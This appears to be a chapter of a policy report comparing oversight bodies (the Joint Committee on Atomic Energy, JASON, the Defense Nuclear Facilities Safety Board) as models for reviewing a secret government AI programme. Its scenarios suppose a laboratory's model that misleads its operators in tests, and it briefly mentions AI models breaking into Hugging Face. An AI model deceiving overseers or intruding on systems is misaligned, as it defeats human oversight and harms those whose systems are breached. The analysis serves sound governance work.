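Congress can still impose waiting periods after *Chadha*, such as the one the Pentagon must observe before starting a new special access programme. But to block a programme, a modern committee would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it. If the president wanted the secret AI programme, the committee would probably lose. It would do better to threaten the programme's funding, since an agency needs new money every year and Congress can attach conditions to it.

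### The Fermi reactor, 1956

The hardest test of the committee's rights concerned a civilian power station. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reconstructs the episode largely from government files.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a venture led by Walker Cisler of the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach in Michigan, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to be a fast breeder, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. Only weeks before the application, the core of the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted in about two seconds during a test.

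The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advised the AEC, reported to the agency on 6 June. The panel found too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It added that it was "impossible to say" whether further experiments would settle the matter in time. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineer who led the panel's work on fast reactors, told AEC staff that he was about 95 per cent confident in the experiments but that some colleagues were only 50 per cent confident.

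The AEC did not tell the Joint Committee about the letter. On 28 June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House appropriations subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the panel's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for research money. He also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman. Anderson later wrote that Murray believed the AEC would ignore the warning and grant the permit.

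The committee with the strongest right to information in Congress learned of a serious safety warning three weeks late, from a dissenting official. The statute's wording was adequate, but the AEC regarded the letter as internal advice on a pending decision. Its staff argued that advisers would be less useful and less independent if their letters went to Congress before the agency had acted. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, also thought the letter would mislead anyone who had not followed the discussions behind it. Both arguments have some force, and managers of a secret AI programme would surely make them about a critical memo from their own testers.

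On 13 July the AEC sent Anderson the letter and asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential". The committee sent it back. Anderson insisted that people living near reactors, and their state governments, should know about the hazards, and he told Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, what the panel had found. Williams then asked the AEC for a copy, but it refused.

The commissioners voted three to one on 1 August to allow construction, on condition that the company prove the reactor safe before running it. Murray, who voted against, wanted the press release to mention that the decision was not unanimous, but the others declined. In October the AEC finally published the panel's letter, after the commissioners discovered that Price had given the company a copy in mid-June. The company had therefore read the warning about its reactor before anyone told the Joint Committee. The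 AEC admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

The committee's anger did not stop the project. Three trade unions challenged the permit after Anderson suggested to Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers that his union step in. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit, even though its opinion described the panel's report as "at best noncommittal" on safety. The justices held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure and that the AEC needed to make its definitive safety finding only before the reactor operated. That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it weakens the later check. Cisler's company had spent $8 million before it had a permit, and a regulator will find it harder to refuse an operating licence once the plant is built. The same problem would arise if officials approved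 an expensive training run and postponed the safety decision until the model was finished.

The committee had more success in changing the procedure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, whose main purpose was to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, also established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in statute. The panel now had to report on each application for a power reactor, and the AEC had to publish the report except for any classified parts. This made routinely public the kind of letter that had earlier reached Congress through a dissenter. The law also required public hearings. By November 1957 the panel was sending formal reports under the amended Act, such as its *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. The panel's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) reviewed the Fermi plant again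 when the company applied to run the reactor at very low power.

In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium in the Fermi reactor, and some of the fuel melted. There was no serious release of radiation. Brooks had written ten years earlier that new technology always brings surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety.

The episode is good evidence for a right to be told, but it has two limits. First, the panel's letter was confidential but not classified, so Anderson could describe it to a governor. If it had concerned a bomb, he would have had to keep it within a small circle, and the 1957 law would not have made it public. Second, the committee's leaders had a partisan motive. The Democrats among them wanted the government to build reactors itself, and the House had narrowly defeated their bill a week before the AEC's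 vote. It was an election year, and a safety problem at a privately owned reactor helped their case. They might have been less interested in a warning about one of their own projects.

### Capture by a mission

Some critics have drawn almost the opposite lesson from the committee's history, arguing that access turned the overseers into partners of those they oversaw. The usual word for this is capture, which means that an overseer comes to serve the interests it is supposed to check.

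Some of the complaints came from the committee's own members. Representative Craig Hosmer said in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Symington was shocked when he joined, above all by the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was promoting nuclear-powered ships and submarines that cost billions of dollars. The committee's staff seemed to be allied with Rickover's supporters in the Navy. Years earlier, by one scholar's account, the committee had saved the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from admirals who opposed it.

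Yet the committee was independent of the AEC. It fought Strauss for years over information, and he declined another term in 1958. Its members were loyal to nuclear technology itself, and Green and Rosenthal considered this "positive sense of mission" the essence of the committee. From late 1949 it urged a willing but cautious AEC to expand its programmes. Supporters credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the 1956 debate over government reactors, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee spoke of "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat".

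Representative Chet Holifield of California took safety more seriously than most members. Mazuzan and Walker recount that he opposed the first version of the Price-Anderson bill in 1956 because he thought it would encourage private companies to take "blind risks with human lives". He wanted reactors built at isolated government sites until engineers knew more. But even he wanted more reactors sooner. He co-sponsored the bill for government reactors and called for a "crash effort" to take the lead in nuclear electricity.

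The usual remedies for capture aim to separate the overseer from the agency, for example by limiting the movement of staff between them. They would not have helped much here, because the Joint Committee could quarrel often with the AEC and still share its purpose. An AI committee might do the same. If its members believed that the United States had to beat China to artificial general intelligence, they could criticise a secret laboratory for delay and waste without ever asking whether it should pause. Supporters of the Manhattan Project-style programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024 would bring that goal to the committee.

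Overseers who share a programme's mission can still do some safety work. In late 1960 members of the committee inspected American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe. Alarmed by how poorly some were protected, they urged the government to improve control over the weapons. President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for them in 1962. Outsiders had successfully reviewed the safety of a highly secret programme, but better locks did not threaten that programme and may have made it easier to defend.

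The committee protected uranium miners less well. Doctors from the US Public Health Service began studying the miners in 1950, and their research later confirmed that radon in badly ventilated mines was causing lung cancer. The AEC was the main buyer of the ore, but the committee did not hold hearings specifically on the miners' radiation exposure until 1967. Its members had full legal power to learn about the danger and did not make it a priority, though the delay alone does not prove that they put production first.

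Symington's case suggests that access to secrets need not have caused the committee's capture, since he had access to the same secrets as his colleagues and became more critical. The committee's monopoly seems a better explanation. One small group held all the information and all the jurisdiction over nuclear policy, so no rival committee could ask questions that the joint committee's members found unwelcome. Green and Rosenthal observed that the committee and the executive branch tended to settle important matters by negotiation, without public debate. If the monopoly explains the capture, a government could copy the committee's right to be informed without copying its monopoly.

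### Abolition, and the idea of a revival

By the early 1970s nuclear power had a different set of critics, who worried about accidents, waste and the spread of weapons. Committee members began to disagree with each other, and some wanted to widen the committee's remit to energy in general. In 1973 Dixie Lee Ray, the AEC's new chairman, reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's approval and faced no consequences.

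In 1974 Congress replaced the AEC with two agencies, one for regulation and one for research and development, because critics saw a conflict of interest in having the same agency promote and regulate reactors. The House gave its Interior committee a share of the oversight. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped the committee of power the following January, and that summer both chambers voted to abolish it.

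*Public Law 95-110* (1977) completed the abolition of the Joint Committee but kept the most valuable part of the arrangement, the duty to keep Congress informed. The Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must keep the ordinary committees with jurisdiction over them "fully and currently informed". The Defense and State Departments have a similar duty on the national security side of nuclear energy. Congress evidently still wanted to be told about nuclear matters, but no longer wanted to hear everything through one committee.

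In the early 1950s, Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a committee for intelligence modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, an undated CIA note from that period, sets out the agency's objections. The Joint Committee exercised control over the Atomic Energy Commission, which the CIA considered the executive's job. The CIA also argued that an intelligence committee would have too little to do, because the agency needed less than one new law a year, whereas members of a single Congress had introduced more than 20 bills on atomic energy. The committee's staff would then have to justify their jobs by continually reviewing the agency's plans and operations. In a body that reviews AI safety, continual review of this kind would be an excellent use of staff time.

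The note's complaint about leaks is more serious. That morning's newspapers had carried details of the hydrogen bomb that came from members of the Joint Committee, including some that its chairman had disclosed officially. The CIA had an obvious interest in avoiding supervision, but a secret AI laboratory would also worry about leaks and could use that worry to limit what it shared.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It suggested either a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber with power over both authorisations and appropriations. That October the Senate reorganised its own oversight, but neither this reorganisation nor the intelligence reform bills that the two chambers passed created a joint committee.

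Several things probably counted against a new joint committee. The existing intelligence committees' founding resolutions already had the same "fully and currently informed" wording, so it was unclear what a new committee would add. Most legislators in the 1950s knew and cared little about the technical side of atomic energy and deferred to the few who did, whereas many members in 2004 had strong views on terrorism and intelligence and were unlikely to defer to anyone. Joint committees had also lost their prestige. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, a senior Republican Senate aide said that nobody wanted to serve on one and that a joint committee would "weaken oversight, not strengthen it". The aide was anonymous and worked for a chamber with powers to protect, so the claim about oversight deserves less trust than the claim that nobody wanted to serve.

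AI in 2026 looks more like intelligence in 2004 than like atomic energy in 1946, because members of many committees already have opinions about it and would not easily give up their share of jurisdiction.

### The committee by the six tests

The Joint Committee had about as strong a legal right to information as a legislature can create, but officials fulfilled their duty to inform it only when they expected to suffer for breaking it. The AEC of the 1950s had to return to the committee for construction money, new laws and the confirmation of its leaders. The intelligence committees are owed the same duty in the same words, but with less effect, which suggests that this leverage mattered more than the wording. A statute for AI could also be more precise. If it required a laboratory to forward any written safety objection from its testers within a few days, managers could not argue, as the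 AEC did, that an objection was merely internal advice.

The committee's authority was also exceptional, although *Chadha* and rivalry with other committees would reduce it today. Its independence is harder to judge. The president could not dismiss its members, and no agency could revoke their access to secrets, because legislators have that access by virtue of their office. This made them independent of the people they reviewed, but they still depended on the technology's success.

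The committee reported more to the public than its reputation for secrecy suggests. The Online Books Page's *More about United States. Congress. Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* lists a long run of published hearings and reports, including hearings in 1959 on the biological and environmental effects of nuclear war and one in 1975 on a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. Its findings on classified matters, however, mostly stayed with the committee and the officials it dealt with. The committee was also durable by most standards, lasting 30 years. Its statute protected it from hostile presidents, but not from a Congress that had lost faith in nuclear power.

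Competence is the weakest point in applying the model to AI. The committee's members read a letter in which engineers admitted they did not know whether the Fermi reactor would become unstable as it heated up, and they understood the significance of the AEC going ahead anyway. A legislator can do that well without training in physics, but the members did not assess the reactor's stability themselves.

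No legislator could do the work behind such a letter, and a staff of 20 could not do it for a large AI programme while also drafting bills and checking budgets. Even for a single incident, the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. The 1946 Act allowed the committee's staff to borrow the AEC's engineers. Staff of a joint committee on AI could borrow the laboratory's engineers in the same way, but would then depend on the people under review to explain the evidence. The committee would need a standing panel of outside experts who had access to checkpoints and logs and sent their written doubts to the committee and the laboratory on the same day.

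## Expert judgement free of the sponsor: the JASON scientists

The members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy understood the warning about the Fermi reactor, but they needed engineers to write it. JASON's cleared scientists give the government that kind of technical judgement on secret work. They have a reputation for giving agencies unwelcome advice. They also depend on those agencies for questions and money, and they have twice lost the contract that pays for their work.

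### Judgement, money and agenda

Reviewers are independent in judgement if their sponsor cannot dictate their conclusions, in funding if the sponsor cannot cut off their money, and in agenda if the reviewers can choose what to examine. JASON's members largely control their conclusions, but not their funding or agenda.

The difference would matter in the secret laboratory whose new model misleads its operators in some tests. Suppose the managers ask a group of outside scientists whether a new training method will save computing time, and the scientists report that it won't. They reached that conclusion without interference, and the managers may well dislike it. But the scientists haven't examined the misleading behaviour, because nobody asked them to, and they may not know it exists. If the managers want no more bad news, they can stop ordering studies.

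Reviewers who fear losing the next contract may also soften their current report. JASON's members probably feel this pressure less than most consultants, because they have jobs elsewhere and would lose only part of their work if the contract were cancelled.

### How JASON works

A group of physicists formed JASON in 1960, after winning Pentagon money to spend a summer learning about the military's problems, according to *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* (WAMC/NPR, 2019). Probably its most famous study proposed sensors that aircraft could drop into the jungle to detect North Vietnamese troops and supplies moving south. The sensors worked imperfectly and caused controversy, but Ann Finkbeiner, who wrote a history of the group, credits them with laying the groundwork for modern electronic warfare. JASON has designed military technology as well as criticised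 it, and safety has never been its main work.

JASON had about 50 members in 2002 and has about 70 now. Existing members choose the new ones, which is rare among government advisory panels. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that officials therefore cannot skew a study by appointing political allies, as it accused the first Trump administration of doing at the Defense Business Board.

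An agency commissions and pays for each JASON study. According to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the Pentagon has a master contract with MITRE, which manages JASON, but this contract funds nothing by itself. Each study is a separate order under the contract, and any federal agency can place one.

Most JASON orders are small. Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program* lists the orders from 2021 and the first half of 2022. Apart from a $30.7 million order for running the programme, they ranged from about $30,000 to $680,000, and six studies ordered in June 2022 cost about $205,000 each. The AI agents that helped METR and Redwood Research read the records of the Hugging Face break-in cost roughly twice as much as one of those studies. A serious study of a frontier model would need a bigger order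 than JASON usually gets.

MITRE arranges at least four meetings a year, prepares study proposals and provides secure rooms and computers. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) lists the Pentagon's requirements for whoever does this job next, which include managing clearances up to Top Secret and for special access programmes. JASON's members do most of their work in the summer. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reports that they met that year in La Jolla, California, from mid-June to early August, as they had for many years.

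This arrangement solves the need-to-know problem fairly well. When an agency commissions a study, the work becomes an official task, and the agency has a reason to supply evidence because it has paid for an answer, though it has much less reason to do so for questions it did not ask.

The agency also owns the report. Most JASON reports are secret or restricted, and agencies have withheld even some that contain no classified information. The Agriculture Department refused to release one on measuring crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. According to the FAS, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave the same reason for withholding an unclassified report called "Counterspace", and added that it contained information covered by arms export controls. In January 2015 Steven Aftergood, who ran the FAS's work on government secrecy, requested JASON material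 from the Pentagon. Six years later the Department of Defense (2021) told him that it had found 528 pages and that its JASON programme manager had decided to withhold them all.

### Nuclear tests and plutonium pits

Two studies of nuclear weapons show JASON at its best. In 1995 the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear test explosions, and officials disagreed about whether the treaty should still allow very small ones. The Energy Department asked JASON what such tests would add to confidence in the weapons the country meant to keep. The physicist Sidney Drell led a team of JASON members and career scientists and engineers from the weapons laboratories. They drew on secret records of more than 1,000 past tests and considered what experiments of different sizes could reveal.

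The team concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing weapons without further testing. Test explosions of up to 500 tons of TNT might help maintain that confidence in the long run, but only if they continued indefinitely, which would defeat the purpose of a ban. That August President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all test explosions, however small. The study helped settle the American position on a question where the weapons laboratories had an interest in the answer. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) credits it with helping the treaty "become reality", which somewhat overstates the result, since the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force.

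In 2006 JASON assessed how long plutonium pits last. A pit is the core of a nuclear weapon's first stage, and its radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, had assumed a minimum life of 45 to 60 years and wanted a factory to make replacements. Scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories examined old pits, as well as plutonium samples they had aged faster by adding a more radioactive form of the metal. JASON reviewed their data and analysis but did not run its own experiments. It concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years and that the laboratories had reasonable remedies for the rest. The finding gave Congress a strong reason to doubt that the country needed a large new pit factory soon.

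The NNSA later commissioned another study of ageing pits. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reported in early 2020 that JASON had finished it and that the report was classified. In a short public letter, JASON complained that the laboratories had neglected research on ageing for a decade and urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible. This strengthened the NNSA's case for a factory, which JASON's earlier study had weakened, and is some evidence that JASON's members were following the data rather than a policy.

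The quality of the evidence helped in both cases. The 1995 team had half a century of test results, and the 2006 reviewers had measurements of a metal whose properties change slowly. The weapons scientists on the 1995 team had knowledge that the professors lacked, but including them meant that people from the laboratories helped judge their own work. The 2006 review depended even more on the laboratories, which produced the data. An AI review that relied on the developer's tests would have the same weakness. Reviewers could find faulty reasoning but would probably not notice that the developer had never run a particular test.

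It is hard to know how typical these successes are, because the public hears mainly about studies that agencies released or politicians used. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, said in 2019 that people should look more closely at who assigned JASON its work and whether policymakers could use it. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across one JASON study in more than a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality".

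### The 2017 study of artificial intelligence

In January 2017 JASON finished a study for the Defense Department titled *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. It reviewed the state of AI research and its possible military uses, and distinguished AI in general from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The FAS quoted its judgement that AI was "of great importance" to the department's missions. Military uses already included weapons and other systems with some autonomy. The report described AI as the key technology in the Pentagon's plan to regain an advantage over its most capable rivals.

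The study dismissed the largest risks. The Verge quoted its statement that most computer scientists found the supposed existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". The study traced these fears to AGI, which it called a small area of research, and said the AI boom was unlikely to bring AGI much closer. It described AGI's fame as disproportionate to its size and success, as ITPro also reported in *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*.

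This was a largely fair description of the field in 2017, when few researchers worked on AGI under that name, but a poor guide to the following decade. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who had shared computing's Turing Award for deep learning, signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. By then it was hard to call the worry uninformed, whether or not it was correct. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put the pursuit of AGI first among its key recommendations to Congress. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These documents describe how a developer will test for and reduce the risks of more capable models.

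JASON based its forecast on the assumption that AGI would remain a minor subject, separate from mainstream AI, but the largest companies in the field have since made AGI their goal. None of this proves that AI threatens human existence. The study was more useful on nearer-term problems. In it, JASON warned that systems based on deep learning were hard to verify and debug, and that adversaries could attack them. Reviewers of frontier models still find this to be true.

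The study also shows a limit to independence of judgement. Nobody seems to have pushed JASON towards its conclusion about existential threats, but its members appear to have relied on the prevailing opinion among computer scientists to judge whether the field was dangerous. In the weapons studies, they could check specialists' claims against test records and measurements. No comparable evidence existed for machines that nobody had yet built. An AI reviewer will often lack such evidence too, and should then report how much the experts disagree and what evidence might change their minds. The reactor safety panel did something like this in its 1956 letter on the Fermi plant.

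A wrong forecast would have mattered less if someone had asked JASON to revisit it every year. JASON also produced a study of AI in health care, but it appears to have published nothing on frontier AI in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon's description of JASON's recent work, reproduced on the federal contract-tracking website HigherGov, mentions space systems, sensors, cyber problems and ageing plutonium but not AI. Most of JASON's reports are secret, so it may have studied frontier AI without the public knowing.

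### DARPA and the choice of members

The first threat to JASON's funding came from a dispute over its right to choose its members. In late 2001 DARPA, which had held the JASON contract for many years, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused, saying that the three did not meet its standards. DARPA then complained that the group had too many physicists and cancelled the contract.

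JASON found another sponsor within months. On 10 May 2002 it signed a $3.3 million contract, lasting until the end of that year, with a more senior Pentagon research office. Steven Koonin, the physicist who chaired the group, told Physics Today that it had about 15 studies to work on and that about half of its work was classified.

DARPA had reason to think JASON's membership was too narrow. All the members were then tenured professors at major research universities, and computing was becoming more important to defence. But if JASON had given in to DARPA over membership, every later sponsor would have known that it could buy seats in the group. JASON later broadened its membership at its own pace, and by 2019 some members worked in private industry.

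The same dispute could easily arise over AI. A sponsor might reasonably complain that JASON had too few people who had trained a large model, and then propose candidates from companies that hope to win government AI contracts.

### The cancellation of 2019

The Pentagon came closer to ending JASON in 2019. The master contract was due to expire on 31 March, and officials had begun a competition for a new five-year contract the previous November. They cancelled the competition three days before the expiry date. Hilton (2019) told MITRE in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* that the Pentagon's research and engineering office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare, and that a new master contract for one study made no economic sense.

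Without a master contract, other agencies could not order studies either. Someone close to the programme told Defense One that JASON was set up to do 10 to 15 studies a year and could not operate with only one. The economic argument is also questionable. Levinson, in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, put the programme's average spending at $6.6 million a year, while the Pentagon was then requesting about $104 billion for research and engineering.

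Aftergood told NPR that JASON had offered "the opposite of cheerleading" and that the department had perhaps decided to stop paying for it, but the former intelligence official who spoke to Defense News saw no sinister motive. Nobody has publicly produced evidence that a particular report provoked the decision. The Pentagon had to do very little, which should worry anyone designing a review body. It didn't need to dismiss a scientist or suppress a finding, and its spokeswoman could say accurately that it had not terminated the contract.

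The NNSA rescued JASON because it wanted answers to its own technical questions. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*, the agency had three JASON studies planned or under way, on plutonium ageing, the detection of nuclear explosions and the cybersecurity of operating equipment. In late April it announced that it intended to take over the contract. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support* dates the award to 6 June 2019 and puts its eventual value at $12 million. An agency would be less eager to rescue reviewers who had just advised it to stop an expensive AI training run.

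Members of both parties and both chambers of Congress protested in May and asked the Pentagon to help find JASON a permanent home. In December Congress passed that year's defence authorisation act. One section, *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), required the Secretary of Defense to seek JASON's advice "on an ongoing basis", including on "methods to defeat existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security". Other agencies could again order studies if they paid the full cost. The Secretary had to send the defence committees an annual summary of JASON's studies and spending. Before ending the arrangement, the Secretary had to send them a report on the consequences and on other sources of advice, then wait 180 days.

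The law gives JASON more protection than it had before, but has weaknesses. The Secretary only has to "seek" to engage the group. The waiting period applies if the Secretary terminates the arrangement, but in 2019 the Pentagon let a contract expire and insisted that this was not termination. A future official could try the same argument, although the law's phrase about ongoing advice would count against it. The law also did not guarantee any money. For the 2021 fiscal year the Pentagon requested nothing for JASON, the FAS reported, and the House added $3 million for overheads. In March 2021 the Pentagon finally gave MITRE, the only bidder, a new master contract worth up to $47 million.

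### The contract that ran out in August 2026

That contract lasted until 2026, when JASON's position again became uncertain. The Pentagon extended the period for placing orders from 31 March to 27 August. By March, agencies had used about 98 per cent of the contract's spending limit, and GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) records that the department decided to raise it.

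On 21 May the Pentagon asked which organisations might want to manage JASON next. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* shows that the Pentagon planned to restrict the competition to FFRDCs, such as those that MITRE runs, and similar centres at universities, because it needed "unbiased research". Replies were due by 4 June, which left 12 weeks to hold a competition and sign a contract. The competition that the Pentagon abandoned in 2019 had already taken more than four months.

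JASON stayed open after the master contract expired because MITRE still had a one-year order to manage the programme. HigherGov (2026) lists the order as worth up to $7.0 million and running from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027. By July the government had committed about 23 per cent of that money. An order placed before the master contract expired can continue afterwards, but agencies need a current master contract to order new studies. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a successor contract or a further extension by December 2026. If it has arranged neither, JASON has management and meeting space until the end of February 2027 but no ordinary way to receive new questions.

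Congress may also change JASON's advisory role. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's version of the next defence authorisation act, includes a section that would do so. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June.

### Could JASON review a secret AI programme?

JASON could not usefully start an AI inquiry unasked. Its members may think about whatever they like and can suggest topics, but they need an agency to pay for a study and show them the evidence. A secret laboratory worried about its schedule might never request one. Congress could order one instead. The defence bill it passed in December 2019 also called for JASON assessments of electronic warfare programmes and of options for replacing a nuclear warhead, according to the FAS. A law could similarly require a yearly study of every classified frontier AI effort, and the phrase about existential threats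 already covers the subject. But Congress would have to know about the effort, and it would be choosing the question months in advance.

JASON would be even less suited to following a training run month by month. Its members have other jobs for most of the year, and the required minimum of four meetings would leave about three months between reviews. If a laboratory began training in September, it could finish and start using the model before the next summer study. Incidents can unfold faster still, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face within a few days. JASON also writes shorter "letter" studies, which might help after an incident, but somebody would still have to order one and arrange access. JASON would be better at slow, thorough work, such as examining a completed run's records to find out why a model had learned to mislead people, or checking whether a laboratory's tests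 could detect such behaviour.

Finding suitable AI experts would be difficult but probably not impossible. Many university researchers consult for the companies that build frontier models, or rely on them for grants or computing power. Clearances normally require American citizenship, which would exclude much of the academic field. JASON could still draw on statisticians, computer security specialists and machine learning professors who have no money at stake, along with former company researchers who have sold their shares. To add current knowledge, it could adapt the 1995 team's approach by inviting a few laboratory engineers to join the work and answer questions, while reserving the conclusions for members with no ties to the laboratory. The engineers might still hesitate to criticise their employer.

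JASON's members can work on special access programmes, so their access to secrets can be excellent, but it extends only as far as the sponsor's question. A sponsor that wanted a real review of an AI system would have to specify in the order that JASON could see checkpoints, training records and monitoring logs. The group's competence in physics is beyond serious doubt, but the 2017 study suggests that its competence in AI is uneven. Its independence of judgement is the quality most worth copying, and the main reason for that independence is that the group chooses its own members. An AI review body could do the same even if a statute provided its money and powers.

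The group has no authority to make anyone answer its reports, so a laboratory could read one, disagree and carry on training. Its reporting is nearly as weak. The defence committees learn from the annual summary which studies the Pentagon's arrangement has paid for and can ask for the reports, but the law does not require anyone to send them the findings. If the scientists discovered something alarming in a secret AI programme, they could tell the agency that ran it but would need permission to tell almost anyone else.

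JASON has lasted 66 years, more than twice as long as the Joint Committee, and has survived the loss of two sponsors. Both times it had a few months to find another part of the government that wanted its work. A body that reviewed only AI safety would have fewer potential sponsors than one that also studies satellites, crops and the census, so it might not find a new sponsor if it lost its first.

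## Power to compel an answer: the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) makes a formal recommendation about safety at the Department of Energy's (DOE's) nuclear weapons plants, the Secretary of Energy must by law accept or reject it in writing by a deadline. Congress gave the Board this power over secret industrial work in 1988. JASON's sponsors, by contrast, can ignore its reports without explanation. By 2026, four of the Board's five seats were empty and it could no longer make formal recommendations.

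### Between advice and a veto

Reviewers with the least authority can only advise, as JASON does. Those with more can compel a reasoned answer, and those with the most can halt the work.

Suppose reviewers urge the secret laboratory to stop training the model that misleads its operators. If they can only advise, the director can file their letter without replying. If they can require an answer, the director must sign a statement, perhaps that the behaviour appears only in artificial tests. The reviewers can check that claim, and investigators can find it later if it proves wrong. If the reviewers can halt the work, training stops even if the director disagrees.

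A duty to answer works mainly through the fear of blame. Officials will usually hesitate to reject sound advice if they must publish their reasons. But the duty does little to restrain an official who is willing to give a bad reason, and it does nothing about one who never replies unless somebody else punishes the failure to reply.

Before 1988 the Energy Department judged the safety of its own weapons plants. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission power over civilian reactors but not over weapons plants. The urgent need for a nuclear deterrent had put production ahead of safety at those plants, according to the Government Accountability Office's review *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, legislators doubted that the department could keep the plants safe without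 outside oversight. In 1988 Congress created the Board, which was independent of the department but had no power to write regulations or impose penalties.

Congress probably didn't make the Board a regulator because a regulator could have interrupted the supply of weapons. Rocky Flats, near Denver, was then the only factory making plutonium pits. Most of the plants dated from the 1940s and 1950s and would have been difficult to license by modern standards. The statute reflects this worry. If a recommendation would affect the Secretary's ability to meet the stockpile's requirements, the Secretary can report that to the President and Congress instead of carrying it out.

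The department still defends this division of power. In a March 2026 memo, two of its senior officials wrote that the Secretary, as "owner and operator" of the plants, must always keep the final decision. A government building AI in secret would very likely take the same view of its laboratory, so the power to compel an answer may be the most authority over the work that it would willingly give outsiders.

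### How a formal recommendation works

The Board's five members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The President nominates them for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. They lead a staff of about 110, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs. Resident inspectors work at five of the ten active sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge. Other engineers cover the remaining sites and report monthly. An inspector at a plant every week may notice a crew starting to skip a step, which a JASON summer study would probably miss.

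The department and its contractors must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The law is unusual because it largely reverses the usual need-to-know rule. The Board can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses. DOE (2026) says it supplies more than 3,000 documents in a typical year.

Before the Board makes a formal recommendation, the Atomic Energy Act requires it to send the Secretary a draft and allow 30 days for comments. The Board must consider the risk and whether its proposal is technically and economically feasible. It then sends the Secretary the final version and publishes the unclassified parts. The public has 30 days to comment, and the Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part. The Board may extend the Secretary's deadline by up to 45 days.

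If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the Board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and report it to Congress. For anything the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce an implementation plan and can take 45 more if it explains the delay. It must normally finish the work within a year of sending the plan or tell Congress why it can't. Even without extensions or a dispute, 165 days can pass between the first draft of a recommendation and an implementation plan.

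A faster process applies to an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. The Board sends its recommendation to the President and the Secretary at the same time, the Secretary advises the President, and the President decides. The Board still cannot stop the work itself. It must promptly publish its recommendation and send it to the congressional committees, and the President must tell those committees the decision and the reasons for it.

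The Board's legal authority also excludes the reactors of nuclear-powered ships, sites that do no defence work, facilities owned by the uranium company Centrus, and civilian waste stores that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses. It does not cover the transport of nuclear explosives and materials, although the Board has reviewed transport within a single site.

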